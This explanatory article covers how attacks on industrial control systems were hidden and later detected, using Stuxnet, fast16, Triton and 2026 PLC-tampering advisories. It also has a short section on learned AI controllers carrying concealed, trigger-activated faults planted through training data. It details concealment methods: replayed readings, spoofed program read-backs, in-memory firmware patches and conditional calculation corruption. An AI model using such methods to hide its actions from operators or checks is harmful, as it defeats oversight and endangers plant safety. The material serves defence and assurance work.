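# Detecting hidden manipulation of industrial control systems and assuring AI controllers in critical infrastructure

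## What is an industrial control system, and how can a change to it be hidden?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and screens that runs a physical process, such as those in power grids, waterworks, refineries and chemical plants. Security agencies often use the broader term operational technology (OT), which also covers building automation, door-access systems and other programmable equipment that acts on the physical world. Most attacks on these systems are obvious because production stops or a ransom note appears. A few have changed the process while the control-room screens continued to show normal operation, which makes them hard for plant staff to detect. Software that learns from data how to control equipment poses a related problem, because it can contain a fault that no engineer wrote and no test has exposed.

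### One reading and one command

A water tank is enough to show the parts. It has a cross-section of 10 m². Water flows in at 50 litres per second and out at 30, which leaves a surplus of 20 litres, or 0.02 m³, every second. The level therefore rises by

(0.05 − 0.03) m³/s × 60 s ÷ 10 m² = 0.12 m per minute.

A sensor reports the level once a minute, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.01 m. The error in the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of about 0.014 m, so a true rise of 0.12 m is much larger than this error. The tank overflows at 4.0 m. A float switch at 3.9 m, a separate device with its own wiring, signals only whether the water has reached it. If the level starts at 2.0 m and nobody closes the inlet, the tank overflows in just under 17 minutes.

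The level reading goes first to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the target that staff have chosen, and works out what the inlet valve should do. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a control loop. A sensor measures, a controller calculates, and an actuator such as a valve or breaker acts on the process. Loops repeat every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. The measurement from one loop can also determine the set point of the next, so a wrong number in one loop can affect others.

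The PLC also keeps the reading in its memory, and a supervisory computer called the control server collects a copy from there. In one of NIST's examples, the server polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and the link to a remote site may run over radio, a telephone line or a satellite. The server archives this copy and sends another to the operator display, the control-room screens on which staff see the plant. Engineers call the screens the human-machine interface, or HMI, and the supervisory system behind them SCADA.

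A command follows the same path in reverse. The operator sees that the tank is filling and sends a command to close the inlet valve. The server passes the command to the PLC, the PLC's program determines whether and how to carry it out, and an electrical output moves the valve. The operator usually knows that the valve has closed because the PLC reports it closed or because the level on the screen stops rising.

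The engineering workstation is the computer on which engineers write the PLC's program and settings, save them as a project file and load them into the PLC. It gives its user more control than the operator display, where an operator can choose a set point but can't change what the PLC does with it. The control server, or logic in the PLC itself, compares each reading with a limit and raises an alarm to alert staff when the reading crosses it.

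The safety instrumented system is meant to be separate from the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts the process down when a measurement leaves safe limits. In the tank, a very simple version would be a float switch wired directly to its own shut-off valve. According to NIST, designers traditionally did not connect safety systems to the control system, so that a failure in one could not harm the other. Some newer products connect the two so that the control system can receive information from the safety system, which is convenient but reduces the separation.

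Apart from the safety system, then, staff see the plant through the same equipment that an attacker may control. They could walk out to the tank and look, but a large supervisory system may cover hundreds of remote stations. Components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and many lack encryption, error logging or password protection, so a reading or command may arrive without proof of where it came from. Staff also cannot easily stop a continuous process to inspect it, because plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Duplicate equipment helps against breakdowns, but two servers that poll the same PLC will both show any false level it reports, and NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

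MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes cases where the process is in a very different state from the one shown on operators' screens. It adds that operators who trust the false display may themselves give the command that causes the damage.

### Four ways of hiding a change

**False readings** are the most direct way to hide a change. The water in the tank rises by 0.12 m a minute while the display shows a steady 2.0 m, with a centimetre of realistic noise. Stuxnet, the sabotage program aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, used a version of this method by replaying old process data. The effect depends on where the false value enters. If it enters before the PLC, the PLC also acts on the wrong level and leaves the inlet open, even though its program is unchanged. If it enters between the PLC and the screen, the PLC still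 receives the true level and only the operators are misled.

An attacker can instead leave the readings alone and **alter the control logic**, the program inside the PLC. The inlet valve might then ignore the set point, or obey it except on a day the attacker chooses. The display still shows the level rising, so an attentive operator will notice, but will probably suspect a stuck valve before suspecting the program. To hide the rising level as well, the attacker has to do more than alter the logic. The attackers who tampered with US controllers in 2026 also manipulated operator displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

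**Disabled alarms or trips** (automatic shutdowns) require no false data. If someone moves the tank's high-level alarm to 4.2 m, above the rim, it will never sound. Every reading on the screen remains true, and on an ordinary day the plant behaves as before. Protective functions are dormant most of the time, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) points out, so reporting can look normal after someone has altered them. People discover the change when they test the alarm, or when it should sound and doesn't.

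The fourth way, **corrupted engineering calculations**, introduces an error before any of this equipment is involved. Engineers use software to work out how large a vessel should be, how fast it fills and where its limits should be set. Suppose a design program treats the tank's cross-section as 12 m² when it is really 10 m². The program then predicts that the level will rise 0.10 m a minute and take 20 minutes to go from 2.0 m to overflow, which is more than three minutes too long. An engineer who uses those figures to set the alarm and valve timings builds the error into the plant, even though every device works as specified. The known case is malware called fast16, whose oldest parts date from about 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) traces how it altered the output of physics simulation software, and only when a simulation met particular conditions.

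NIST's list of possible incidents includes modified software, altered alarm thresholds, interference with safety systems, and false information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes. It understandably leaves out corrupted calculations, because that tampering happens on an office or laboratory computer. But the omission means a security team watching only the control network would have no reason to check those computers.

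### How often attacks have physical effects

Cyberattacks with physical effects are still uncommon in the public record. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 worldwide in 2025, down from 76 the year before. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protective hardware for industrial networks, and Hale and Walhof come from ICS STRIVE, an incident repository. The count includes only deliberate attacks on industry, buildings or transport that had a physical effect, such as a production stoppage, damage or injury, and only those the whole team could agree on with high confidence from a public source.

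The 57 incidents include attacks that hit only office computers but stopped production as a result, so 57 is not the number of tampered plants. Using the same data, Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, attributed 23 of the cases to ransomware, 11 to hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) and 3 to states. The attacker is unknown in most of the remaining cases, and Ginter and colleagues think that most of those were ransomware too. In 65% of cases, the public reports gave too little detail to show how the attack had impaired operations.

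Such a count is also most likely to miss attacks that involve hidden manipulation. If someone wears out a plant's pumps while the screens show normal running, the maintenance department records a series of faulty pumps. Ginter and colleagues argue that large numbers of serious attacks cannot be going unreported, because people notice when the lights go out. This argument is convincing for blackouts, but much less so for slow damage or a gradual loss of product quality.

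Surveys produce higher numbers because they count a broader range of incidents. In the 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 22% of 330 respondents had suffered some kind of security incident, but Ginter and colleagues calculate that only about ten of them had an engineering system degraded or disabled. The share reporting an incident rose to about a third in the following year's survey, according to *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

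Physical attacks seem to have been limited more by attackers' lack of knowledge of the machinery than by lack of access to it. The security firm Kaspersky listed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached equipment, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Hiding an attack takes the same knowledge, and probably more of it, because nobody can fake a plausible tank level without knowing how the tank normally fills and drains. Researchers at Dragos, another security firm, found several groups now collecting this kind of information by mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

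### Learned controllers and concealed faults

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, not from rules written by an engineer. A conventional controller for the tank might use one line in the PLC's program to close the inlet valve at a chosen level, and anyone who can read the program can find that line and check the level. A neural network trained on ten years of tank records might close the valve at the same moment on every ordinary day, but it would do so using a large set of numerical weights instead of a readable rule. Engineers learn how those weights act together mainly by running the network and observing what it does.

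That makes it possible to have a concealed fault: a defect, planted or accidental, that does not show in normal operation or testing. Suppose the level never passed 3.5 m in those ten years. The network then had no examples from above that height, and no one can be sure how it will behave there. Or suppose someone with access to the training data taught it to hold the valve open whenever a certain rare pattern of readings appears. In both cases the daily record shows no problem. Systems without learned controllers can also have concealed faults, such as an alarm limit that an intruder has moved above the rim of the tank.

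Governments already treat AI in plants as a practical matter. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It lists risks including process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Drift is a problem because a model can legitimately pass its acceptance test and then go wrong months later, as pumps wear and demand changes.

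A tampered plant and a faulty learned controller pose the same problem, because each supplies the evidence used to check it. An operator who doubts the PLC looks at a screen that displays the PLC's data, and an engineer who doubts its program may check a copy read from the PLC itself. The dependence is less obvious with a learned controller. Its good record consists of its own past decisions, which also determined the conditions the plant reached. If the controller has always kept the tank below 3.5 m, its years of data include none from 3.8 m.

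An attacker may falsify the evidence, whereas with an accidental fault the evidence is true but does not cover the situation that matters. In either case, more data of the same kind will not settle the doubt. Against false displays, MITRE recommends validating the data over a separate communication channel. Such a channel should carry an independent measurement, which is a reading that reaches its user by a path that the suspected fault or attacker cannot alter. In the tank, only the float switch can provide one, and it shows only whether the water has reached a point 0.1 m below the rim. At 0.12 m a minute, the water rises from there to the rim in 50 seconds, which is less than the interval between two level readings.

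## How were Stuxnet and fast16 hidden, and what gave them away?

Stuxnet falsified much of the evidence that plant staff would normally have used to find it. Its target was almost certainly the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where several thousand gas centrifuges raised the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Their rotors turned 63,000 times a minute and could break if the gas pressure rose too high or the speed was wrong. Stuxnet contained two payloads, or sets of sabotage code, although popular accounts tend to describe a single attack with fake readings on the screens. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist who helped decode the payloads, showed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that they acted on different controllers and hid in different ways.

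### The overpressure payload

The older payload targeted the PLCs of the plant's protection system. Iran's centrifuges failed often, so when one vibrated too much, this system closed the valves around it and kept the rest of its cascade, a group of 164 linked centrifuges, running. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage of a cascade raised the pressure there, and an exhaust valve then released the excess. The payload stopped gas from flowing out of the cascade and kept the exhaust valves shut, so the pressure rose.

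A PLC normally copies the electrical signals from its sensors into a table in memory, and the control program reads the table. Stuxnet took over this copying. On ordinary days it passed the true values through. Before an attack it saved the table once a second for 21 seconds, and during the attack it wrote those 21 copies back in a loop. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the security firm Symantec's main report on the case, based its description of the one-second copies on a disabled version of the code.

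The plant's own program kept running, but it calculated with the recorded values, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The attack code meanwhile worked with the real inputs. In November 2010, the Langner Group compared replaying the recorded values to feeding an observation camera with pre-recorded video.

Stuxnet inserted the false values inside the PLC, so the operator display and any alarm software received them too. Each value had been a true reading shortly before, so no single one looked wrong. But the values repeated every 21 seconds, which real sensor noise does not do, and a statistical test on the readings or their residuals might have caught the repetition.

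Each stage had its own small pressure controller, which opened the exhaust valve when its sensor measured too much pressure, so replay alone would not have kept the valves shut. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these controllers so that they read any pressure as normal. If so, the controllers gave no protection despite having their own sensors, because the infected PLC could change their settings over a data link.

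The payload also limited its damage. It monitored the centrifuges, most likely through their vibration sensors, and stopped before a catastrophe. Letting the gas solidify would have wrecked hundreds of machines per PLC at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily during an attack.

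### The rotor-speed payload

In 2009 the attackers turned to a different set of PLCs, which controlled the speed of the centrifuge motors. One attack by the new payload raised the speed by a third for 15 minutes. The next took 50 minutes to slow the rotors almost to a standstill and bring them back up. Falliere and colleagues calculated that the code waited for about 13 days of normal running before the first attack, and about 27 days between attacks.

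The two main analyses disagree about how this payload hid the changes. Falliere and colleagues reported that Stuxnet recorded the normal frequencies of the motor drives and played them back to the supervisory software. Langner, writing two years later, said the attack code simply suspended the plant's program, which updated the speed values in the PLC's memory. The memory therefore kept the last values from before the attack, and any screen that read them showed a constant speed. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so nobody would have expected the figure to change. Langner describes the belief that the rotor-speed attack replayed recorded inputs as the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

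The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Langner's argument concerns code on the PLC, while Falliere and colleagues describe playback through a library on Windows computers, which Langner does not discuss at that point. On either account, a display fed by the infected PLC would have shown normal speed. Whether anyone at Natanz watched such a display is less certain, because Langner could not find the relevant supervisory software in any photograph or video of the control rooms.

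The newer payload hid much less. It did not touch the protection system, which kept isolating broken centrifuges and showing each one on its screen as a grey dot instead of a green one. Staff could see that machines were failing, but not why. But the attack may also have disabled an automatic response, because it halted a part of the PLC program that runs every 100 milliseconds and often handles urgent conditions. Falliere and colleagues point out that if the plant's engineers had put a controlled shutdown there, operators who noticed a problem could not have used it.

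### Hiding the altered PLC code

An engineer who suspected a PLC's program would connect an engineering workstation and read the program back. At Natanz that meant using Siemens's Step 7 software, which communicates with the PLC through a single library file. Stuxnet renamed that file and put its own version in its place. According to the November 2010 edition of Symantec's dossier, the false version passed calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions straight to the original and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read, write and list blocks of PLC code.

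When the engineer asked for an infected block, the library returned a cleaned copy, and when the engineer asked for a list of blocks, it left out the ones Stuxnet had added. The library also infected any new version of the main program as the engineer loaded it, so trying to remove the malicious code by reloading the program from the same workstation put the code back.

All of this concealment depended on the infected workstation. The added instructions were at the very start of the PLC's main program, where an engineer with a clean computer could have read them. On the Windows side, an ordinary file search would have turned up the renamed library. An infected supervisory computer also queried the PLCs every five seconds for data that did not belong to the plant's program, and Langner says no control-system security specialist could have missed this traffic in a proper laboratory.

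But someone would have needed a reason to check the controller's program and an uninfected computer to check it with. A colleague's workstation might also have been infected, because Stuxnet copied itself into project files and ran when an engineer opened one. Two engineers who shared a project could therefore both have read back the same clean-looking program from the controller.

### From a Windows infection to a centrifuge plant

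In 2007, an unidentified person submitted the first known sample of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products, but investigators learned nothing from it. The sample contained the overpressure payload, but from the outside it looked like an ordinary Step 7 project, or at worst a pirated one. The only oddity Langner mentions is that it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. The sample also could not spread by itself, so someone had to carry it to the right computer.

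The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet could spread over local networks and on USB sticks. The later ones exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and used driver files signed with stolen certificates. These features helped Stuxnet reach computers its creators could no longer reach directly, but they also made it conspicuous. On 17 June 2010, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported a program that spread through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. The journalist Kim Zetter adds, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* (2026), that machines outside Natanz had begun to crash.

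The next clues all concerned Windows. On 16 July Microsoft published a warning about the shortcut flaw, and the certificate company Verisign revoked the certificate stolen from the chip maker Realtek. On 17 July the antivirus firm ESET found a driver signed with a second company's certificate. Siemens said on 19 July that it was investigating infections of its supervisory software, which was the first public sign that industrial equipment was involved. On 20 July Symantec began to monitor the infected computers' traffic to the attackers' servers. By the end of September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60% in Iran.

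Symantec reported on 6 August that Stuxnet could place code on a PLC and hide it. In November, the company's analysts wrote that they could describe every instruction but still could not tell whether a given output drove a pump, a centrifuge or a turbine. They had also found two numbers that the code searched for in the PLC's configuration, but did not know what the numbers meant. By February 2011 they had learned that these were registered identifiers for motor drives made by two companies, one in Finland and one in Tehran. The code acted only if it found at least 33 such drives, and it was written for drives running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

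The overpressure payload took longest to explain. It was present but switched off in the 2010 versions, and Falliere and colleagues thought it was unfinished. Langner first assumed that the two attacks ran at the same time, and later that the simpler one came first. Researchers learned that the overpressure attack, the more complicated of the two, was older and had been complete only after they identified the 2007 sample as Stuxnet.

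### What staff and inspectors could have noticed

Broken centrifuges were the most visible evidence of sabotage at Natanz, but they were poor evidence because Iran had struggled with this type of centrifuge for years and had built its protection system around constant breakage. Official press photographs from 2008 show a control-room screen with two centrifuges marked as isolated, which seems to have concerned nobody. In the summer of 2010, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so staff could replace broken ones without first finding out why they had failed.

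Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were no better placed to find the cause. Their 2009 reports showed that the plant was having problems, but Langner says these could have had a completely different origin. Nobody outside Iran knows how many PLCs Stuxnet infected. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a research group that follows nuclear proliferation, concluded that if the aim was to destroy a limited number of centrifuges and stay hidden, the attack may have succeeded for a while. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused trouble in a limited number of centrifuges. That supports the claim of physical damage, but he gave no figure and did not name Stuxnet.

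Other signs were less direct. Langner argues that staff could have heard the rotor-speed attack, because the noise in the hall would have changed as 164 or more machines slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and sped up again. But they would have had to take off their ear protection at the right moment, on one day in a month. An experienced engineer debugging the PLC might also have noticed that its normal program had stopped for up to an hour. An independent measurement, such as a pressure gauge with its own display, would have given a more reliable warning, but there is no public evidence that Natanz had one.

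A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team did no testing of its own and followed the findings published abroad. This suggests that no one at the plant had noticed, though someone may have and Iran may have kept it secret.

### What fast16 changed

fast16, the earlier example of corrupted engineering calculations, altered simulations on ordinary Windows computers and never touched a running plant. Its main program carries a build date of 30 August 2005, and its driver, the component that does the tampering, is six weeks older. Both dates come from SentinelLABS (2026), in *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, the first public analysis. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and it published the work in April 2026.

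Fast16's driver sat between the disk and the programs that used it. When a user started a simulation program that fast16 recognised, the driver changed the program's instructions as they passed into memory. The file on the disk stayed the same, so an engineer who compared it on a clean computer with the supplier's original would have found no difference.

SentinelLABS showed that the added code distorted high-precision arithmetic, but could not determine what the arithmetic was for. It named three candidate programs, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), published the same month, reconstructed part of the distortion. The code left results below one threshold unchanged, replaced those above a second threshold with a fixed value, and adjusted those in between using a linear formula. Reversemode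 guessed that the target was the strength of some material. As with Stuxnet's PLC code in November 2010, analysts could follow the arithmetic exactly without knowing which physical quantity it described.

In May 2026 Symantec identified two target programs, LS-DYNA and a similar package called AUTODYN, and worked out the conditions under which fast16 acted. In the versions of the attack that Symantec describes most fully, all of these had to hold:

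- The user had chosen one of a few mathematical models for high explosives.
- Certain values in the simulation had risen to five times their starting level.
- The simulated material had passed a density of 30 g/cm³.

Uranium has a density of about 19 g/cm³ at rest. According to Symantec, it reaches 30 g/cm³ only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze a core. A car-crash simulation on an infected computer would therefore have given correct results, as would the standard problems engineers usually use to test such software. This makes fast16 a good example of a concealed fault with a trigger, because it could be exposed only by running the type of calculation it was built to corrupt.

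Once the conditions held, the code gradually reduced the calculated pressure. In one version, the pressure fell linearly from its full value at a density of 30 g/cm³ to 1% of that value at 60 g/cm³, which would make it about 3% too low at 31 g/cm³ and 10% too low at 33 g/cm³. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a change of 1 to 5% unusual. Symantec is more doubtful that the tampering always went unnoticed, because the code changed single outputs without changing related ones, and an expert might have noticed the inconsistency.

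It is also unclear whether the false results made designs look better or worse than they were. Zetter reports that they made successful designs look like failures, so that engineers would waste time fixing a problem that did not exist. In Symantec's test, the material appeared more compressed than it should have been, but its report leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd results. Albright doubts that any faulty figure was used in real hardware.

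### Twenty years without a finding

Someone uploaded a sample of fast16 to VirusTotal in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne came across it in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years, until he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk used AI to help decode it, according to Zetter. When they published their findings in April 2026, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the file, with limited confidence.

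SentinelLABS found fast16 by searching old malware for an embedded copy of Lua, a small scripting language that several advanced espionage tools had used. One of the files it found contained a leftover path from the developers' computer, which ended in the name fast16. The same name appears in US National Security Agency (NSA) material that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. It is in a list of drivers that NSA operators might come across on a computer they had broken into, with the remark "Nothing to see here – carry on". In Zetter's account, the clues are the same, but the leak drew Guerrero-Saade's attention first.

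Investigators found both operations through traces in software. Stuxnet was exposed by a Windows flaw and stolen certificates, and fast16 by a scripting engine and a file path. Nobody is publicly known to have found either one because a pressure, a speed or a simulation result looked wrong. This doesn't prove that physical evidence is useless, because victims who notice such anomalies rarely publish them.

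Stuxnet also spread further than fast16, which probably explains much of the difference in how long they stayed hidden. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz, and some of their owners could contact antivirus companies for help. fast16 copied itself only to machines on the same local network, and it did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products.

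### Who was the target, and who wrote it?

The code is strong evidence about the kind of work fast16 was meant to disrupt. The choice of explosive models and the density threshold fit the simulation of a uranium implosion weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security, which worked with Symantec, notes that the simulated material is far denser than the metals commonly studied in commercial uses of these programs.

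The evidence that Iran was the target is circumstantial. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain of it. Albright told her, more cautiously, that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria, but thinks the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. His institute's analysis, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran "a credible target". Albright says academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs at the time. SentinelLABS points to reporting on Iranian weapons-related modelling, but the review of that subject by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) covers recent studies, which are weak evidence about 2005. Intelligence agencies also disagreed about whether Iran had an active weapons programme that year. US intelligence later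 judged that it had stopped in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed that it had resumed.

The leaked list is the best evidence about who wrote fast16. It shows that the NSA knew the driver's name and told its operators to leave it alone, which suggests an American or allied tool but does not identify the author. SentinelLABS also found a type of version marker common in old Unix development, which it associates with government or military work, but many civilian programmers used such markers too. No government has acknowledged fast16, and no victim has come forward.

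There is some evidence that the attackers used fast16 for a long time. Its code contains separate sets of rules for up to ten builds of the simulation programs, and the developers seem to have added support for at least one older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have noticed strange results, blamed the simulation software and gone back to an earlier version, which the attackers then had to cover as well. The company calls this evidence anecdotal.

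### Why a second computer gave the same answer

SentinelLABS says that checking a calculation on a separate system would have defeated fast16. But the program spread to other computers on the network, and each of them would have produced the same error. If an engineer doubted a result and reran the calculation on one of these computers, the matching answer would have seemed to confirm it.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how little such a match is worth. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the first computer is corrupted. A second computer gives the same answer. Two clean computers always agree, and so do two infected ones. If the second machine has only a 1% chance of infection whatever the state of the first, the match reduces the engineer's suspicion to

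(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.1%.

If the two share a network, and infection of the first means a 95% chance of infection of the second, the suspicion remains at

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%.

The engineer has done the same work in both cases, and in the second has learned almost nothing.

Using a different program might not have helped either. An engineer could reasonably have checked an LS-DYNA result in AUTODYN, which was developed separately, but fast16 had rules for both. A useful check would have required a computer that had never been on that network or received software from it, or other evidence, such as a physical experiment. According to Albright, Iran's remaining weapons research at the time was probably limited to computer simulations, so its engineers would have had no experiment to compare them with.

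## How can operators tell that a controller's program has been altered?

In April 2026 the FBI and other US agencies warned in advisory AA26-097A that a group linked to Iran was attacking PLCs. On 22 July they updated the advisory with a case in which the altered program still ran the equipment. The attackers had loaded a changed project file into the victim's PLC. The file kept the ladder logic (the diagram-like code in which engineers write many PLC programs) that the downstream equipment needed, but it also contained new logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits.

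Suppose one line of the water tank's program closes the inlet valve when the level reaches 3.8 m. A change of this kind leaves that line in place but adds another that cancels its effect. The tank still fills and drains as usual on an ordinary day, and an engineer who checks the original line will find it intact.

In April the agencies reported only that the attackers had copied project files from PLCs and falsified operator displays. By July the FBI and CISA had also found modified and deleted logic, including disabled shutdowns and alarms. The agencies give no date for the altered file, so the July findings may reflect newer attacks or new information about older ones.

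The attackers found poorly configured PLCs that were reachable from the internet and connected to them from rented servers, using the manufacturers' own programming software. They did not need a new software flaw, because the PLCs processed this as a normal program load. The agencies say that a few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The trade magazine Drives & Controls (2026) reports that, after the warning, news emerged of cyberattacks on water utilities in at least seven US states.

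Altered programs can also stay in place for a long time. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their ladder logic. The agencies say that malicious code is still being observed, so either some owners have never checked their controllers or attackers are still installing it.

### Comparing the program with a known-good copy

The agencies' main advice is to compare the program running on the PLC with a known-good copy. An engineer reads the program back from the PLC and reviews the differences with the vendor's software and by eye.

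They recommend inspecting reusable code modules, which Rockwell Automation calls Add-On Instructions and other manufacturers call function blocks. An engineer writes such a module once and calls it wherever the program needs it. A waterworks with 20 tanks might use one module for all 20 high-level alarms. If someone changes the code inside that module, all 20 alarms can fail even though the main program, which only calls the module, still matches the stored copy. The input and output configuration also needs checking, because it determines which physical signal each value in the program refers to.

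The stored copy may itself be wrong. If an attacker alters a program in March and the plant makes a backup in April, the backup contains the alteration, and restoring it puts the malicious logic back. The agencies therefore tell owners to check a backup before restoring it and to keep backups offline. Plants also make legitimate changes without updating the stored copy. A comparison then shows differences unrelated to an attack, and staff may get used to ignoring them. A change log lets an engineer match each difference to a work order.

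Some operators have no readable copy of the program. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they worked with treat PLC code as confidential and cannot show it even to their security contractors. Suppliers own some of the core logic and do not share it with the operators.

Vendors' integrity tools typically calculate a checksum, a short value that almost always changes if any part of the program does. Staff record the checksum when they know the program is good, store it where an attacker can't reach it, and compare it with the current one. The comparison is quick enough to do every day. But a checksum doesn't show what has changed, and a tool that covers only the program will miss a change to the software it runs on.

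Both methods also depend on an accurate reading of the program on the PLC. Stuxnet showed engineers a clean copy, and a checksum calculated from that copy would have matched too. Even an uninfected workstation relies on the PLC to supply the data, and a compromised PLC could supply a false copy.

Many controllers have a physical mode switch, often operated by a key. In the run position, it prevents anyone from changing the program remotely, and the agencies advise keeping it there except during an authorised update. However, this also protects a program that attackers have already altered. In April, the agencies advised owners to turn the switch to run, but they did not add until July that owners should check the project file first.

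### Triton changed the software under the program

The malware known as Triton, HatMan or Trisis made a change that a comparison of plant programs would largely have missed. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), attackers used it in August 2017 against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers.

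CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes how the HatMan malware altered safety controllers. From a computer on the safety network, it loaded what looked like an ordinary program into a controller. That program added code to the firmware, the manufacturer's software that runs the controller and carries out the plant's program. The added code let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run more code whenever they wanted. The malware then overwrote its own installer with a program that did nothing.

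An engineer who compared the controller's program with a good copy might therefore have found one extra, harmless-looking item and no changes to the plant's own safety logic. CISA thinks the attackers probably also had a tool to disturb the process through the ordinary control system while the safety system could not respond, but no such tool has become public.

The refinery shut down before anything like that happened. The controllers have redundant processors, so the system can keep working if one fails. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated, found that the processors' copies of the application code failed a validation check. Some controllers then entered a failed-safe state, which stopped the process automatically.

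FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. In CISA's tests, at least one main processor faulted when the malware tried more than once to write its program, which fits this explanation. A check that compares the processors with each other saved the refinery. If the attackers' code had loaded identically and without a fault on all of them, the check would have found no difference.

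Nobody found the malware after an earlier shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, one of the responders, told an industry conference in January 2019 that a safety controller had also stopped the plant in June 2017, and that the manufacturer's engineers had treated this as a mechanical problem. That was a reasonable first guess, because safety controllers are built to stop the process when their own hardware fails. The second shutdown, two months later, affected several controllers, which made a faulty part a much less plausible explanation.

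The August shutdown led to an internal investigation, which uncovered the malware. FireEye found that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the safety system and reprogrammed the controllers from there. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that investigators from Schneider Electric, FireEye and US agencies attributed the break-in to multiple security lapses. In April 2019, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same attackers had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility.

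The malware checked the key position of the controller's mode switch before it tried to load its program, so a key in the run position would probably have stopped this version. Once the extra code was in the firmware, the controller carried out the attackers' commands in every key position, so turning the key would no longer have helped.

### Inspecting memory

Triton changed only the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory, so an engineer who compared the permanently stored firmware with the manufacturer's original would have found no difference. Finding the added code requires reading the working memory and comparing the parts that stay constant during operation with what the firmware and program should have put there.

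Restarting the controller makes alterations harder to detect, because a full reset removes Triton's changes and the evidence of them. A technician who restarts a faulty safety controller and sees it run normally may conclude that the fault was temporary. If the attackers still control the workstation, they can then install the code again.

Triconex controllers have a built-in check that compares working memory with permanent memory, but Triton altered that check as well. More generally, when an engineer reads a controller's memory through its normal connection, the firmware supplies the reading, and the firmware may itself have been altered. Reading the memory through a hardware connection on the circuit board avoids this problem but usually means taking the controller out of service, so memory inspection is useful for an investigation but impractical as a daily check.

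Scanning the workstation is easier but less informative. CISA published a pattern that antivirus tools can use to recognise Triton's files, but warned that this method is unreliable because the files may no longer be on the workstation. The scan cannot run on the safety controller.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a device prove what code it runs. In a typical design, a verifier on another computer sends the device a fresh random number. A protected component in the device calculates a fingerprint of the code, combines it with the random number and signs the result with a key that the rest of the device can't read. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Because the random number is new each time, an attacker can't record a correct answer and reuse it later.

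Attestation is stronger than an ordinary checksum because altered firmware can't simply forge the answer. But many PLCs in service lack the component it requires. Zhou and colleagues note that attestation often requires invasive hardware changes or the manufacturer's support.

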